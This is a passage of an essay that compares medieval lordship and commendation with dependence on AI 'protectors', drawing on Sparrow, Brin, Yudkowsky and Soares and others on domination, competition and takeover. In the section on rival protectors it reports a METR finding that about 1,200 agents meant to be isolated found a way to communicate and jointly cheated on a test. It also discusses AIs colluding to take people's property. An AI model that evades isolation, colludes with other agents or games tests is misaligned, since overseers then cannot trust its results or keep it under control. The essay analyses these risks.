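The modern counterpart of the farm would be whatever the next generation needed to live without the protector. Suppose a town lets an AI system defend and run its electricity supply, rebuilds the equipment to suit that system and stops training engineers. Children born there ten years later will depend on the system without having agreed to it. Those who grow up leaving their decisions to an AI, as in *When Autonomy Breaks*, might not know what their parents gave up.

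A fixed term would help somewhat, although Frankish land loans were renewed every five years and this did nothing for the borrowers' children. A renewal date would protect the next generation only if the town could refuse to renew, and for that it would need working equipment and trained people when the contract ran out.

### A protector that also judges

A user who suspects that an AI protector has made a mistake, or has favoured its owner, needs somebody else to ask. The Privacy Guardian Agent would show its reasons and estimate how reliable its assessments were. This is useful, but the user would rely on the agent for both the advice and the means of judging it. This hardly matters with a privacy tool, but if the same system also kept the user's records, wrote his letters and advised him on the law, it would have some of the advantages of a lord who held the local court.

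The philosopher Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that such power is harmful even if nobody abuses it. Sparrow draws on Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices as it pleases, whether or not it does. On this account, power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can contest its decisions and, in the last resort, remove it. They could not remove a superintelligent AI, which by assumption could outwit them. Sparrow concludes that they would be like the pets of a kind owner and would have a strong incentive to flatter the AI.

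Sparrow would count English villeins around 1300 as unfree even where custom kept their rents low, because they could not sue their lords. He would be right, since lords sometimes overrode custom when they wanted more. Still, most villeins would have cared a great deal whether their lord kept to custom. For the same reason, Sparrow seems wrong to call the effort to make AI friendly a "distraction". If people are going to live under a power they cannot remove, its intentions will affect them every day.

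Outside authorities can help people who depend on a protector. In 811, free men could bypass their count and appeal to Charlemagne's envoys, which the counts disliked. Customers of an AI protector would need courts and inspectors that did not rely on the same AI for evidence. A judge who used it to summarise a case would be a little like an envoy who stayed with the count and heard only his side.

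Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting AIs make contracts and own property, as companies do, to reduce the risk of conflict with people. They argue that under current law, people and advanced AIs will probably be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by permanently disabling the other, whatever the other does, even though the conflict would badly harm both.

Medieval contracts give this idea limited support. Groß saw the Lorraine land loans as agreements between legal equals, but the Tours formula shows that equal penalties can still favour the richer side. A contract with an AI would give a person little protection if no court could enforce it.

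### Rivals that compete or collude

In *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the novelist David Brin says he thinks competition is the only method that has ever restrained powerful people. In markets, courts, science and elections, rivals expose one another's errors. He therefore wants many kinds of AI that hold each other accountable, and otherwise expects "eons of top-down rigidity". He hopes that future "AI lords" will see the advantages of such competition.

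Medieval experience supports Brin to a point, because competition among lords helped serfs who were able to move. He also recognises that AIs might find it hard to stay separate enough to compete sincerely, and that every competitive system needs somebody to make and enforce its rules.

Scale could also be a problem. In North and Thomas's account, the rising cost of guarding more families limited the size of a manor and left room for other lords. Software has no such limit. Carvalho expects that a few AI companies in Silicon Valley and China could dominate the world market, since customers anywhere can use or download their products.

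People might not benefit even if there were many protectors. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs could respect one another's property and still take people's, just as a farmer who collects eggs from his hens does not get a reputation as a thief. AIs might also be able to inspect one another's minds for honesty, or jointly build a new AI that both sides trusted. People could not take part because they could not tell a trustworthy design from a swindle.

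If AI protectors could verify one another's promises, they would have solved the problem that undermined lords' agreements to return runaways, and could keep customers from switching without a state to enforce their agreements. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate that July and organised large joint projects to cheat on a test. Those agents all belonged to one company and gained from the same cheats, so protectors from rival companies might behave differently.

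### Lords needed peasants

The most important difference between a lord and an AI protector is that the lord needed peasants to work his fields. Peasants could bargain by working slowly, running away or, as in Catalonia, fighting for the king. People would have much less to bargain with if an AI could do all of this work itself, or if its owners had robots to do it.

*The Intelligence Curse* argues that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people produce taxes and profits and can threaten their hold on power. Advanced AI could remove the economic reason. Countries that live on oil show what might happen next. Oman and Equatorial Guinea received similar resource income per head, a little over 8,000 dollars, and the same autocrats had ruled both since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality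 in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

Rulers who do not need their people's work sometimes treat them well. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom the essays quote, think this depends on the threats the rulers see to their own position. An AI that no human group could threaten would not have that reason to treat people well. If a company or a government owns the AI, its owners may still fear voters and crowds. *The Intelligence Curse* advises readers to worry about the long-run stability of "any arrangement where you have no power".

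But the need for labour was also why lords tied peasants down, as Domar's theory emphasises. An AI that gained nothing from human work would not have this reason to keep people on an estate, so serfdom in the strict sense is unlikely. People might be able to leave easily, but if they wanted continued protection, they might find that nobody had a reason to provide it.

People seeking an AI's protection would still have things to offer at the start, including money, land, legal ownership of companies and the right to vote. Wolfker and Cozpert used their land to get good terms from St Gall, while the clients Salvian described gave most of theirs away at the outset. People who bargained with an AI protector early and kept their property would probably be better off than those who waited until they had little left.

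### Mortality, species and aims

When a lord died, his dependants could sometimes choose again. An AI need not die, so in this respect it is more like an abbey, which outlasted its abbots, than a knight.

Unlike an abbey, an AI protector could change almost overnight, because developers replace their models often and a company can be sold along with its customers. After 1066, Norman lords treated commendations made to their English predecessors as claims to farms. A customer who trusted the present system might similarly find that its next owner understood the agreement differently. The AI looks worse than the lord because the relationship could last longer and be less predictable.

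Lords were also human. They grew old, worried about their souls and knew hunger, so a villager could often guess what would persuade them. An AI might be much harder to understand or to shame. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement imagines a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all of the big decisions, and predicts that humans would soon hold nearly all the power there. It argues from this example that a legal claim does not last long against a far more capable species.

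However, shared humanity did not prevent cruelty, and some of it seems to have come from human pride. Men chose to call themselves "Eats Peasant" because they enjoyed a frightening reputation. An AI without such feelings would have less reason to humiliate anybody. The greater danger would be its indifference or its owner's pride.

The most hopeful difference is that developers can try to shape an AI's aims before anyone depends on it, whereas villagers could not decide what kind of man their next lord would be. If developers could reliably build an AI that cared about the people it protected and did not mind if they left, those people would be safer than any commended man was.

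Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence. He also warns that fixed aims are risky, because the machine's idea of people's interests might drift from their own. Aims that are easy to change create the opposite problem. Schneier (2025), in *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?*, notes that an executive can easily alter the instructions of an AI that runs government services, while a large civil service is slow and awkward to redirect. Medieval custom was also slow to change, which benefited villeins. A protector's aims would have to be hard for its owner to change quietly but possible for its clients to correct, and it is not obvious how to achieve both.

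### The case against the analogy

The best objection is that every lord in the medieval records needed something from the people under him, even if only rent or guard duty. The history contains no example of a protector that needed nothing, so applying it to an AI that needs nothing from people means going well beyond the evidence on the most important point.

A different precedent could lead to a different conclusion. Carvalho thinks the nearest one for his worst case is colonialism's devastation of indigenous societies, in which newcomers with better technology destroyed whole ways of life. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement mentions dodos, whose property rights nobody respected. Both comparisons fit better than serfdom if the AI does not need people. The household example also shows, without any historical comparison, that a family with no alternatives gets bad terms.

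This objection seems right about an AI that is far more capable than people and answers to nobody. It is less convincing about the AI services that companies sell now. These companies need customers' money, compete with one another and can be taken to court, so they are more like the lords around Vic who sold protection to peasants. Customers of these companies can use the medieval agreements as a record of terms that went wrong, such as a promise for life or an undefined duty.

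The agreements cannot show how likely a bad outcome is, because historians do not know what share of commended people's descendants became serfs.
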